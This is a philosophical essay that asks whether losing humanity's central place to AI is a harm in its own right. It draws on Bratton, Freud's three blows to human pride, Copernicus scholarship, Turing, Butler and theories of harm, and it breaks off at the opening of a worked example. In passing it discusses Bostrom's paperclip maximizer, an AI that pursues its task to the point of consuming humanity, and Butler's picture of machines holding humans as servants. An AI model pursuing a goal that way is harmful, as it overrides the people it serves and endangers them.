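# Is the Loss of Human Centrality a Harm of Its Own? AI, Displacement and Harm Without Malice

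## What the question asks

Human centrality is the special place that people have, or believe they have, in the world. No other creature on Earth has matched human thinking, people make the decisions that run their societies, and many traditions have taught that the world exists for the sake of human beings. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that place in doubt, which raises two questions. Would losing it harm people in itself, or only through what came with the loss, such as lost income, lost control or distress? And how does harm from a machine or system that intends nothing differ from harm that someone does out of malice?

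Benjamin Bratton, then a professor of visual arts at the University of California, San Diego, treated the two questions as one in "Outing A.I.", a 2015 New York Times essay. He argued against judging machines by their likeness to people. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a computer counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. In Bratton's view, anyone who looks for human traits in a machine, including cruelty, will miss the ways it is likely to do damage.

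Bratton argued that a machine could wipe people out without wishing them ill. In a longer version of the essay, his chapter of *Alleys of Your Mind* (2015), he borrows the "paperclip maximizer" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this example, an AI given the job of making paperclips does it so well that it uses up the Earth, and humanity with it, for material. The machine is working properly, but it carries success at its task to a ruinous extreme, which Bratton calls artificial idiocy.

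Bratton went on to suggest that people's real fear may be of a machine to which they are irrelevant. The Independent's *Artificial intelligence could kill us because we're stupid, not because it's evil* quoted the sentence that followed: "Worse than being seen as an enemy is not being seen at all." Yet he did not want people to cling to their old importance. In the chapter he calls the discoveries that ended humanity's "false centrality" "priceless accomplishments". His model is Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the middle of the cosmos. A decentering is a discovery or event of that kind. An ego injury is the hurt to pride that it causes, which Sigmund Freud described as a blow to human self-love.

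These claims seem inconsistent. If the old place was false and people are better off without it, why should it be so terrible to go unseen? Part of the answer may be that Bratton was describing a fear, not endorsing it. He hedges the thought with "perhaps", and just before it he dismisses the expectation that a machine must care about humans, for good or ill, as a conceit to abandon. But going unseen also matters practically. He points out that an instruction not to harm humans only makes sense for a machine that can tell what humans are and what harming them would mean. On that reading, the unseen person is like a child behind a reversing truck, in real danger that has nothing to do with wounded pride.

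His case for the gain is that people who insist on their own specialness misjudge the risks of AI, design it badly, miss chances to learn and overlook suffering. For centuries philosophers denied that whales and dolphins could think, because the animals' language was not like ours, and so failed to acknowledge their pain. All of these are consequences, except perhaps the loss of knowledge, which some people value for its own sake. One could accept all this and still wonder whether the central place had any value in itself.

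### Rank, role and self-image

The question is difficult partly because "centrality" can refer to rank, role or self-image. Humans are central in rank if they are the most capable kind of mind known, and in role if society depends on their work and decisions. Self-image is what people believe about their special place, whether or not the belief is true.

All of them have small everyday counterparts. When a grandmaster moves to a small town, the strongest player in the local chess club becomes the second strongest. She has lost rank, but she still runs the club and teaches the beginners, and she may never have thought that chess made her special. A man who founded a bakery loses his role when he hands it to his daughter at seventy. He is still the best baker there, and everyone, including him, still sees him as the man who made the place, but nobody waits for his decision on the orders any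 more, and the shop opens without him. A family that has always believed its ancestors founded the village loses only its self-image when a cousin reads the parish register and finds that they arrived sixty years late. The family still farms the same land as well as before and sits on the same council.

The same separations hold for the human species. Alan Turing described one in a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He said that machines might come to think better than people, and that even if people kept them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ..." In this case people lose rank and their self-image suffers, but they keep the deciding role. Turing compared this to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which he said people don't worry about because those animals have not become much more intelligent.

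People can also lose their role while keeping their rank. *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence* (2015), a reply to Bratton by Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, mentions the credit score that replaces someone's judgment about who should be able to buy a home. The score determines the outcome even though no one thinks it is cleverer than a bank manager.

Antikythera, a research program that Bratton directs, takes from the novelist Stanisław Lem a distinction between technologies that matter most for what they do in the world and those that matter most for what they reveal about it. The telescope is an example of the second kind, and of a change in self-image alone, because it changed how people understood their own situation. The power loom is an example of the first, since it changed who did the weaving. AI may change both self-image and work at once, and people arguing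 about it easily move from one to the other. Bratton makes a similar point in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), where he says he thinks anger at AI often has less to do with what AI does than with what it means.

Bratton's praise of decentering in 2024 applies only partly to AI. Copernicus corrected a mistake, since the Earth had never been at the center. If machines overtake people at thinking, the facts themselves will have changed, because humans really were the most capable minds known. A false belief may be corrected at the same time, such as the belief that only humans could have minds, and Bratton emphasizes that part. But the fact that illusions are bad for people does not make the loss of a true distinction a gain.

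(The phrase "human-centered AI", as in the name of Stanford University's institute, is a different matter. It usually means that the technology should serve human interests, and a society could manage that completely while its people lost rank, role and self-image.)

### The all-else-equal test

An instrumental harm is bad only because of what it leads to. A flat tire can make someone miss a job interview, for example, but it harms nobody if it happens in the garage the night before the car is scrapped. A harm in its own right is bad for someone even when none of its usual consequences follow. The standard candidate is a betrayal that the victim never discovers and that has no effect on his life. Many people feel that it was still bad for him, although a philosopher who thinks all harm depends on experience will deny it.

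The question is whether losing centrality is a harm in itself. Actual cases are poor evidence because so much else goes wrong at the same time. A translator whose clients switch to software loses her fees, her colleagues, some control over her days and probably some sleep. If she is worse off, any of these losses could explain it. Ruling them out requires an all-else-equal test, in which we hold income, safety, freedom and feelings fixed, remove only centrality, and ask whether anyone is worse off.

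To apply the test, imagine a rich, safe society in which machines are better than people at everything. Nobody lacks money, war and most diseases are gone, and people speak, vote, travel and work as they like. A mathematician can spend her morning on a proof, though a machine could have found a shorter one before she sat down. Patients rightly choose machine surgeons. Machines are also better at writing novels, judging legal cases, cooking and comforting a friend. The test requires that people there be exactly as content as people in a second society, which differs only in that its machines are merely useful tools. Is anyone in the first society worse off for living there?

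Answering yes means holding that centrality matters in its own right. People who answer no can still consider displacement harmful, because the actual world guarantees none of the things that the test holds fixed. In *Rocks, Water, Words*, Ricky Crano locates "the real trauma of AI" in the wreckage of people and ecosystems. Someone who shares that view can accept that the imagined society would be a fine place to live and still maintain that no actual society is heading towards it.

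The test works better for some senses of centrality than for others. Because it holds feelings fixed, it excludes ego injury, so Turing's humbled species no longer counts as worse off merely because it feels humbled. Some readers will object that people grieve *because* something has gone, so the grief is a sign of the loss and can't be the whole of it. That may be right, but then someone has to say what has gone apart from the grief, and the test is a way of asking that.

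Role is harder to separate from freedom. If freedom means that nobody interferes with how a person lives, it could survive even if machines made every public decision. But if it includes people governing themselves, then deciding is part of freedom, and people can't lose that role without losing some freedom. If people in the society keep the last word and mostly follow the machines' advice because it is good, they have lost rank and little else. If the machines decide instead, people have lost their role too, even if they live well under the decisions, and a judgment that they are worse off might really be about freedom.

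Readers may also find it hard to keep to the assumptions of an imagined case. They may accept that the society is safe but still suspect that its machines will eventually ruin it. That suspicion can lead them to judge people worse off because of the danger rather than the loss of centrality. The case also raises a question about the grandchildren, who were never first at anything. If they are badly off for that reason, the harm lies in lacking a central place, but if only their grandparents are badly off, it lies in losing one.

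### Harm that nobody meant

The question about malice requires distinguishing malice from indifference and from harm with no author. Malice is harming someone for the sake of harming them, as when a man poisons a well to make his neighbor suffer. Indifference is harming someone in pursuit of another aim, with no regard for the victim, as when a tannery owner fouls the same well to save money on waste disposal. Harm with no author results from many actions or parts, none of which aimed at the harm or could have prevented it alone, as when runoff from four hundred farms ruins the well.

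The paperclip machine seems to be an awkward case of indifference. The tannery owner knows that there are people downstream, but Bratton's worst case is a machine that does not even recognize human beings as separate things, and it is not obvious that a machine can disregard people it never registered. Carrico goes further and asks why, having given up the folklore of the hateful machine, we should keep the folklore of the indifferent one. If a bulldozer swerves into a crowded street because its driver has passed out, it is extremely dangerous, but crediting it with a mind does not help anyone understand the danger. On Carrico's account, what passes for the indifference of machines is the conduct of the people who build, fund and use them. He likewise blames the financial collapse of 2008 on bankers, auditors and regulators, not on their software.

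The bulldozer comparison fits a credit-scoring formula. It fits less well for a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal and finds another route when someone blocks the way, because such a system can more plausibly be said to have "another aim". This doesn't excuse the builders. If they were careless in giving the machine its aim, they were indifferent, however one describes the machine. Bratton (2024) doubts that bad outcomes generally trace back to the faulty intentions of clearly defined actors, and calls a history told that way superficial. So he and Carrico disagree about how much harm has no author, as well as about how to describe machines.

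The two questions also overlap here. Being someone's enemy is a kind of importance, and a weapon built to hunt people at least has an objective that refers to them. The paperclip machine's objective doesn't refer to people at all. But both machines' victims are equally dead, so anyone who says the paperclip machine's victims suffer a worse fate is claiming that being overlooked adds to the harm of being killed. We can apply a version of the same test to that claim by keeping the injuries the same, changing only whether anyone intended them, and asking whether the victim is worse off.

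### What would make it a distinct category

Someone who calls the loss of centrality a distinct category of harm could mean either of two things. The first is that some loss remains after subtracting the lost income, safety and freedom, and the distress. The all-else-equal test is meant to find this remainder. The second is that the harm needs a different remedy. A pension can replace a wage, better engineering can prevent an accident, and a vote can restore some control. People in the imagined society already have all of these, so if they still had a complaint, none of these remedies would meet it.

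A harm can meet one standard but not the other. People may have lost something valuable in itself when they learned that the Earth was not the center of the cosmos, but no remedy existed, old or new, because nobody could make the Earth central again. Humiliation is the opposite case. It is a painful feeling like many others, and no harm remains once the feeling is gone, but money does little to relieve it, so a government that wanted to help would have to try something else.

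When harm is unintended, how to remedy it matters more than whether any harm is left over once the losses are listed. Two people may die of the same poison from the same well, one because a neighbor poisoned it out of spite and the other because of runoff from four hundred farms, and the list of losses could be the same for both. The threat of prison might have stopped the neighbor, but it is hard to see which farmer it would have stopped, since any one of them could truthfully say that the water would have been just as deadly without him.

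## Copernicus, Darwin and Freud as precedents

People who call AI a blow to human pride are usually borrowing from Sigmund Freud. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1917), also titled *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud set out to explain why his theories met with so much hostility. He thought the difficulty was emotional. People disliked what psychoanalysts told them about themselves, and this lack of sympathy made the subject hard for them to understand.

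Freud's explanation starts from narcissism. In his theory, infants direct their whole capacity for love at themselves. As they grow up, they redirect much of it to other people but always keep some for themselves. He thought that humanity as a whole loved itself in the same way, and that scientific research had badly wounded this self-love three times.

The first blow was cosmological. People had believed that the Earth stood still at the center of the universe, and according to Freud they took its position as a visible sign that it ruled the universe, which suited their wish to feel like lords of the world. Copernicus overturned that belief. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had put the Earth in orbit around the sun in the third century BC, but he dated the injury to when people in general accepted the idea. The injury came from learning about the planets' motion, which had not changed.

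The second blow was biological. Freud wrote that humans, not content with dominating the other animals, denied that animals could reason and claimed an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. He thought this conceit developed late, since children see nothing strange in a fairy-tale animal that talks. Darwin and his colleagues then closed the supposed gulf between humans and animals by showing that humans descend from animals.

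Freud called the third blow, the psychological one, "the most painful". Even after Copernicus and Darwin, people could still believe that they ruled their own minds. Freud compared them to an absolute monarch who relies on his highest officials' reports and never goes down to hear his subjects. Freud's patients had thoughts they could not drive away and impulses they disowned. He concluded that "the Ego is not master in its own house", because nobody can wholly tame the sexual drives and consciousness gives an incomplete and unreliable account of the mind.

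Freud had a further reason for expecting the blow from psychoanalysis to hurt most. Philosophers such as Schopenhauer had already written about unconscious drives, and readers had forgiven them because the claim stayed abstract. Psychoanalysts, in Freud's view, proved it with material that touched each person individually. People can accept that the Earth moves and still think well of themselves, but it's harder to accept that their own symptoms stand in for a wish they have banished. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* remarks with amusement that Freud had narcissistically awarded himself the mightiest blow.

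Freud did not invent the pairing of Copernicus and Darwin. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond made it in a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882, calling him "the Copernicus of the organic world." The historian Gabriel Finkelstein told Scientific American that this speech was Freud's source. Freud had once planned to study with du Bois-Reymond, and he trained in Vienna under the man's best friend. (Finkelstein adds that du Bois-Reymond took most of his good ideas from earlier people, so the pairing may be older still.)

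But du Bois-Reymond did not regard Darwin's discovery as an insult. In his view, people had wrongly placed themselves outside the animal kingdom, and thanks to Darwin man could take "his proper place at the head of his brethren." Freud concluded from the same discovery that humans were no better than the other animals. Whether evolution counts as a demotion seems to depend on what someone believed beforehand and which part of the discovery they focus on.

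### Was the center a place of honor?

Freud's first blow depends on the historical claim that people before Copernicus were proud of living at the center. In *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), Dennis Danielson, a professor of English, argues from written sources that most authorities then considered the center the worst place in the universe.

In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter sinks toward the center of the universe. The Earth is there because it is made of the heaviest matter, and the position carries no honor. Medieval writers added a scale of value in which higher was better. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that the nearer things are to the center, the darker and more inert they are. Thomas Aquinas called the Earth the coarsest of all bodies. Dante put hell inside it, with Satan stuck in ice at the exact midpoint. Even Pico della Mirandola, in a work later titled *Oration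 on the Dignity of Man*, placed the human home among "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world."

The early Copernicans thought they were raising the Earth's status. Galileo has a character say that they are trying to "ennoble and perfect it" by placing it in the heavens. Kepler argued that a creature made for contemplation needed to observe from a moving platform. He felt a little sorry for the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter and supposed that they had received four moons as a consolation.

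Danielson's most persuasive evidence may come from John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus. In 1640 Wilkins listed the arguments he had to answer, including one that the Earth must be at the center because it is vile and the center is "the worst place". He is unlikely to have rebutted this argument if no one believed it.

But the same reasoning also slightly supports Freud. Maimonides warned his readers not to think that the spheres and the angels existed for their sake, which suggests that some of them did. Danielson also mentions Saadia Gaon, a medieval theologian who connected the central position with human importance, but cites the historian Rémi Brague's view that Saadia was the only major exception.

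Danielson finds the story changing from about the 1650s, when writers began linking the old astronomy with human conceit. The French popularizer Fontenelle has a character say he is delighted with Copernicus for humbling human vanity, and by Goethe's time the center was seen as a "colossal privilege". Danielson suspects that Copernicus himself caused the confusion by describing the sun as seated at the center on a royal throne, which led people to assume that the center had always been a place of honor. The physicist Mano Singham repeats this explanation in *The Copernican myths* (2007) and adds that religious opponents may have spread the idea of a demotion to turn ordinary believers against the new astronomy. Both explanations are guesses, and Danielson admits that he can't yet prove his suspicions about motive.

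Singham's article drew objections in *Physics Today*. Azaroff (2008) complained in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* that it left out facts supporting the popular account. In a letter under the same heading, Oerter (2008) accused Singham of using a single textbook to create a new myth, that physicists distort history when they teach it. Oerter may be right about the textbooks, but his objection doesn't bear on what Maimonides or Wilkins wrote.

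Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, offers a better defense of Freud in a passage that Singham quotes. Kuhn points out that humans in the old scheme had an "intermediate but focal position between the devils and the angels". The Fall and the Salvation had happened on Earth, so people could believe that they lived at the bottom of the universe and still believe that its religious drama was about them. Copernicus threatened the second belief, even if he gave Earth a better position. If Earth was one of several inhabited planets, it was unclear whether the people on the others had inherited Adam's sin or how they would hear of the Savior.

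In a parallel passage from his lectures, which Scientific American reprints, Freud also says people learned that the Earth was "only a tiny speck" in a system of barely conceivable magnitude. Being small is different from being off-center, and Pascal was frightened by the infinite spaces. Danielson grants that the new astronomy bewildered people, but he doubts that wounded vanity was the reason. He tells of an acquaintance who moved his young family from a basement apartment to a spacious new house and wept because they had been so happy in the basement, even though the move was no loss of status.

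Copernicus, Freud's first example, is therefore a weak case of injured pride. People may have lost a sense of security and a familiar religious picture, but there is little sign that educated Europeans lost a place of honor. Freud treated resistance as a symptom of a wound, but the resistance to Copernicus does not show that he had hurt anyone's pride, because much of it was a reasonable response to the evidence. Singham explains that if the Earth wasn't at the center, nobody could say why things fell down, and that the new system's predictions were no more accurate than the old one's. Danielson and Graney (2014) add that the observations of the day supported a rival scheme by Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circled the sun while the sun circled the Earth.

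### The argument reaches machines

Alan Turing also invoked Copernicus when discussing thinking machines, but for a different purpose from Freud's. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered the objection that machines could not think because God had given souls only to humans. He replied that theological arguments about matters of fact had a bad record, recalling that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against the Copernican theory, an argument that now looked futile.

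The next objection Turing considers, which he named "Heads in the Sand", involves human pride. It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing said that people rarely put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that it would be best if they were *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

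Turing did not think the argument needed refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls. The argument fails as a claim about what machines can do, because a thing can be dreadful and also true. But the dread may still be justified, and Turing never said that it wasn't. A "commanding position" could mean either rank or role, and people who fear losing their role have more than their vanity to protect.

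A year later, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing observed that speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English or responding to sex appeal. He said he could offer none, because he believed no such limits existed. His comparison with pigs and rats suits AI better than the Copernican precedent does, because a pig outthinking its farmer would be a change in the world rather than a discovery about how it had always been.

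Later writers have mostly added to Freud's list. In his 2024 essay, Bratton calls AI a "Copernican Trauma in the making" and sorts reactions to it by psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Deniers insist that AI is only statistics. Bargainers hope to control it with legislation and ethics boards, and the depressed expect it to wipe people out. Bratton says that this is only a typology, that people move between the stages, and that each reaction contains some wisdom. He even credits relentless criticism of the older, logic-based systems with helping to bring about the present ones.

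Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, make a similar diagnosis. They say that people who trivialize AI as a mere tool and people who imagine it as a rival super-agent are both reacting defensively, trying to preserve a flattering picture of humans as the unchallenged center.

That may be true of many people, but a prediction that AI will kill a great many people is correct or incorrect regardless of the forecaster's mood. The astronomers who held out against Copernicus would also have fitted under "denial", though some of them based their view on the data. Bratton allows that the risks of AI are real, but grief for a lost belief is a poor model for fear of an event, and his stage of depression includes a good deal of that fear.

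### A fourth decentering?

Cambria and colleagues propose that AI is the fourth great decentering, after the cosmic, the biological and the psychological. They use the term cognitive decentering for the displacement of humans from their perceived position as the most intelligent beings. Machines can cause this without being conscious, by doing things that people had regarded as distinctively human, such as planning, composing or finding patterns.

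They accept the story of the Copernican demotion that Danielson disputes, but they mainly argue that AI also has practical effects, whereas the earlier wounds were "primarily epistemic", meaning that they changed what people believed. People had to study and reflect to absorb what Copernicus or Darwin had found, but they now encounter AI in predictive text, translation and medical diagnosis. AI can change who sets goals, who checks the results and who defers to whom, and people who rely on it for long enough may lose skills. The paper contains no data on any of this, though the researchers suggest what to measure, including how often people rely on AI when they are unsure and whether years of use reduce their expertise.

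Cambria and colleagues are still fairly hopeful. They say that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud met resistance but that societies eventually absorbed their discoveries into a more mature view of the world, and that human dignity need not rest on being the cleverest. This hope is in tension with their point that AI differs from the earlier cases because it changes who does the work and who decides. If it does differ in this way, the fact that societies adjusted to changes in belief is weak evidence that they will adjust to AI. The researchers seem partly aware of this, since they concede that in the much longer term it is unclear how, or whether, people and AI will work together.

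Tanya Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and the mathematician Terence Tao draw a gentler lesson from astronomy in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They imagine a future in which AI matches or exceeds human experts in every practical respect, and they reject three responses to it. The first is to retreat into pure technique, where it makes no difference who or what did the work. The second is to credit the human mind with some ineffable quality, even as the list of things only humans can do gets shorter. The third is to decide that human thought no longer matters and hand everything over to AI, at the risk of becoming unable to monitor or even understand the machines in charge.

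They themselves suggest a "Copernican view". People used to put human intelligence at the center of the cognitive universe, and now they are discovering, or creating, other "planets" of intelligence. There is no need to argue about which planet is the center. People still care most about the Earth although it has no special status in the laws of physics, and they can likewise remain attached to human thought while accepting that it is one kind among several.

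Klowden and Tao's Copernican view is a good answer to anyone who thinks human life would lose its value if humans weren't special. Parents don't love their child less when a cleverer one joins her school. But unlike other planets, AI can take over work that people used to do, and people may defer to its judgment. Klowden and Tao recognize this difference elsewhere in the paper, where they worry about vanishing entry-level jobs and insist that AI should serve human needs. Their Copernican view offers consolation for a loss of rank or self-image, but the loss of a role needs other remedies.

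In an essay published by Worldcrunch, the theologian Antje Jackelén calls AI an "intellectual" insult to humanity, following Freud's three, and thinks that humanity has coped "quite well" with those. She considers some ways to soften the new insult but finds that they have limits. We could rename the technology "co-intelligence", so that it sounds like a supplement to human minds, deny that it understands anything, or speak of many intelligences, including moral and artistic ones, in which humans still lead. She then imagines that she is terrified of dying and her partner is too upset to help, but an AI assistant gives her advice that she finds caring and valuable. She asks whether it would matter then what she called the assistant, or whether it was really intelligent.

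Her remedies all address the human self-image, but the example is about a woman whose partner used to be the one to comfort her. The partner may be relieved, and the woman may be better off, but describing the machine more modestly won't restore what the partner used to do for her.

### What recovery can show

The ideas of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did not change how much power humans had, but AI might. People went on breeding, hunting and eating animals after Darwin argued that humans were related to them. Freud's idea concerned people's control over their own minds, but he was describing a lack of control that had always existed, so nobody lost any in 1917. He thought that learning about it could help, because an ego that looks into its own depths may avoid falling ill.

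One could object that the contrast is too neat, since the Copernican revolution also shifted power. Cambria and colleagues point out that it weakened the hold of religious and philosophical authorities. But that power went from some people to others. AI also corrects some false beliefs, and the precedents apply to that part of the case.

Three Austrian researchers, Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, ask whether AI might become a fourth, "metaphysical" humiliation. In their account, this would depend on machines becoming conscious and free, and they regard the question as hypothetical. They also say that regulation and careful development could mitigate or even prevent the humiliation, which unintentionally shows how AI differs from the Copernican case. A government could have kept people from hearing that the Earth goes around the sun, but no regulation could have changed the fact. If it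 makes sense to talk of preventing what AI may do to the human place in the world, then it is an event, and it depends on decisions that people are making.

Humanity got over the first three losses, which is fair evidence that people can live well without believing that the universe was arranged around them. In one respect these cases come closer to the all-else-equal test than the displaced translator's does, because a change in astronomy didn't affect most people's wages, safety or freedom. Hardly anyone today would say that his life goes worse because the Earth moves. But these cases test only the loss of a false self-image. They can't show whether a true distinction is worth having, or whether people are worse off when they no longer decide things.

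People can also recover from something that harmed them, as when a broken leg heals. And when a whole society recovers, the people who feel fine may not be the people who were hurt. A devout man who lost his faith over Darwin in 1865 might never have got over it, while his granddaughter learned about evolution at school and found it interesting. A historian would see a society that adapted, even if the man never did. If the harm was distress, it ended when the distress did, but if it was the loss of something valuable, the granddaughter may share that loss without noticing it.

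People may have recovered from the earlier blows partly because they could take pride in having made the discoveries themselves. Danielson mocks modern admirers of Copernicus for reasoning, in effect, "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special." The reasoning may be comical, but it seems to have consoled people. AI offers a similar consolation, since, as Bratton says, making intelligence artificial is a human accomplishment. That consolation will be less available to people who had no part in building the machines, and it may weaken if later machines are mostly the work of earlier ones.

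## Whether losing first rank harms anyone

In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that humans would in time become "the inferior race". He applied Darwin's theory, then still new, to machines. He argued that they were evolving as animals had, but far faster, and through selection for usefulness to people instead of natural selection. He expected that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

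Butler thought humans would probably be better off tamed by machines than in their "present wild state". People mostly treat their animals kindly, he wrote, and machines would have a reason to do the same, since they would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. Yet he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. The letter is partly a joke (he says that nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines), so it's hard to tell how much of it he meant.

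Butler rewrote the letter in 1865 and used the idea again in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. A writer in that country calls the same comfortable future "dishonourable".

People who would accept Butler's future assume that a life goes well if the creature living it is healthy, well fed and content. They also assume that the machines will keep needing us. Butler admits that this need might end if machines learned to reproduce by themselves, and then they would have no reason to be kind to us. This casts doubt on whether humans would be treated well, but it gives no reason to think that rank matters.

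The Erewhonian writer has to assume that a person can be harmed even if he has no complaint about his treatment, but it isn't clear that the harm is loss of rank. Domestic animals don't decide where they live or whether they breed, and Butler describes people "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. Horror at such a life may be horror at servitude, which is the loss of a role. The word "dishonourable" also suggests this, since a runner who loses a fair race has done nothing dishonorable, though she might have if she had agreed to serve the winner for life. To find out whether second place is bad for people, we have to imagine Butler's humans as free but still second to machines, and ask whether any complaint remains.

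### What counts as harm

That requires an account of harm. The leading one is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends against two standard objections. An event harms a person if her life goes worse with it than it would have gone without it, and the size of the harm is the difference:

harm to S from e = W(S without e) − W(S with e)

Here S is the person, e is the event and W is how well the person's life goes as a whole. "Without e" means the possible world most like ours in which e doesn't happen. If a storm wrecks a man's greenhouse and his life rates 67 on some scale when it would have rated 70 without the storm, the storm has harmed him by 3. A negative result means the event benefited the person.

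This formula gives overall harm, after adding up the good and the bad. Philosophers use the term *pro tanto* harm for a bad feature of an event that may be good on balance, such as the sore arm from a vaccination. The dispute about centrality is about *pro tanto* harm, because losing first rank might still be bad in itself even if people are better off overall for having been overtaken, as they may well be if machines cure most diseases.

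One standard difficulty is pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the damage if the first hadn't. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, points out that killing an innocent person is harmful even if someone else would have killed her immediately afterwards. Under the formula, though, the killer has deprived her of only a moment of life. Similarly, suppose one AI company releases a machine in June that overtakes people, and a rival would have released an equally good one in July. Under the formula, the first company has deprived people of only one month of first rank.

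Some philosophers answer that several events can do harm together even when none of them does harm alone. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. For the question about rank, it seems enough to treat the whole development of AI as one event and compare it with a world in which machines never surpass humans, although we can't use that comparison to decide which company to blame.

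The other difficulty is that failing to benefit someone can look like harming them. Hanna discusses an example by Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the formula seems to count Batman as having harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, but Hanna accepts it within limits. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin a little by depriving him of the clubs, and that Batman's change of mind deprived Robin of the same clubs.

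Hanna also considers a reply by Justin Klocksiem, who thinks it matters which outcome was already on its way. We tend to speak of harm when something stops a better outcome that was coming, and of a mere failure to benefit when the better outcome would have needed an intervention. This may explain why people disagree about what we lose to machines. Someone who sees the present as normal will see the loss of first place as a harm. Others think technical progress continues unless governments stop it. On that view, humans could have stayed first only through a worldwide ban, and the lack of one looks more like a failure to benefit.

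Other philosophers reject the comparison with what would have happened. Elizabeth Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, holds that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whatever the alternative was. She measures these against life in a healthy body. Her later list, quoted in *In Defense of Non-Comparative Harm*, adds disease, disability and mental discomfort. Neither list includes coming second to a machine, and it is hard to see how either could, since a person can come second and still have a healthy body and a calm mind.

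Shiffrin objects that Harman never explains why only defects of health should count as harms. She locates harm in a clash between a person's will and her circumstances. In a footnote about medical benefits, she allows that someone may identify with a benefit so strongly that losing it becomes a harm. That could describe a person whose sense of who he is depends on belonging to the cleverest species. But Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives the counterexample of a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud. The order clashes with the child's will but does her no harm. Shiffrin's account also implies little harm under the all-else-equal test. The people in the imagined society are as content as anyone else, so few of them can be living with a severe gap between what they want and what they have.

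Shiffrin thinks harms weigh more than lost benefits, so it matters whether losing first rank is a harm in her sense. The lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, give her example of a rich man who can give his money away only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man below, who keeps the gold. Shiffrin thinks the injured man can still demand compensation, because the donor hurt him without his consent and did not save him from anything worse. If losing first rank were a harm of that kind, the makers of AI could not excuse it by pointing to new luxuries, though they might by pointing to cured diseases.

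Rabenberg takes one counterexample to the non-comparative accounts from the philosopher Matthew Hanser. A genius suffers a brain injury that leaves her with average intelligence. She isn't in a bad state, since most people live with average intelligence, but she has plainly been harmed. She lost abilities, whereas humans keep theirs when machines overtake them, at least until they let their skills decay. They are like a genius who keeps all her abilities but falls in rank when a cleverer colleague arrives. It is much less obvious that anything bad has happened to her.

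Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two approaches and counts a person as harmed if she is worse off or badly off. Being second does not in itself make someone badly off. Dogs have always been second to us, and when we pity a dog, it is for some other reason. So on this account, losing first rank harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been, which depends on what W measures.

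### The imagined society again

W stands for wellbeing, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is good for someone in itself. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* recounts that the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three types in 1984, and that most philosophers still use his scheme. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the life that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective list theorists think certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

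Because the test keeps everyone in the imagined society equally content, a hedonist will say that nobody there is worse off. He reaches this answer without considering rank, so it won't persuade anyone who believes that an undiscovered betrayal can harm its victim.

On a desire theory, the answer depends on what people in the imagined society want. Most of us would like humans to stay ahead of machines, but often because we expect to be safer that way. People in the imagined society are safe in any case, so that reason no longer applies. Some would still want humans to be first, and on a desire theory their lives go slightly worse because they don't have what they want, however cheerful they are.

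On objective list theories of well-being, whether losing first rank harms anyone depends on what is on the list. Friendship, knowledge and freedom are usually included. The test holds freedom fixed, friendships continue, and knowledge probably increases. Achievement is most likely to suffer. A climber who walks to a summit has achieved something even though a helicopter could have landed there, so a machine's ability to do something better isn't enough to undermine a person's achievement. But some achievements, such as discovering a proof, require being first. A mathematician who works out a proof that a machine has already found gains understanding without making a discovery.

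If discovery is on the list of things that make a life go well, a mathematician loses something real when a machine proves a theorem she could have proved. But this loss falls on rather few people, and it comes from machines doing the work. A machine that could have proved the theorem but didn't would have outranked her just the same and taken nothing from her. Rank alone matters only if "belonging to the most capable kind of mind" is a separate item on the list, and anyone who adds it needs to give a reason. Arguments from human dignity and significance are attempts to give one.

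### A worked example

Suppose a fifty-year-old bridge designer would have scored 80 on some scale of wellbeing over her life if machines had remained only tools. Instead, machines overtake people, her firm lets her go, a system she can't overrule takes over the decisions she used to make, and she is miserable about being surpassed. Her life now scores 52 or a little more. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to separate the parts of her loss by giving back what she lost one thing at a time.

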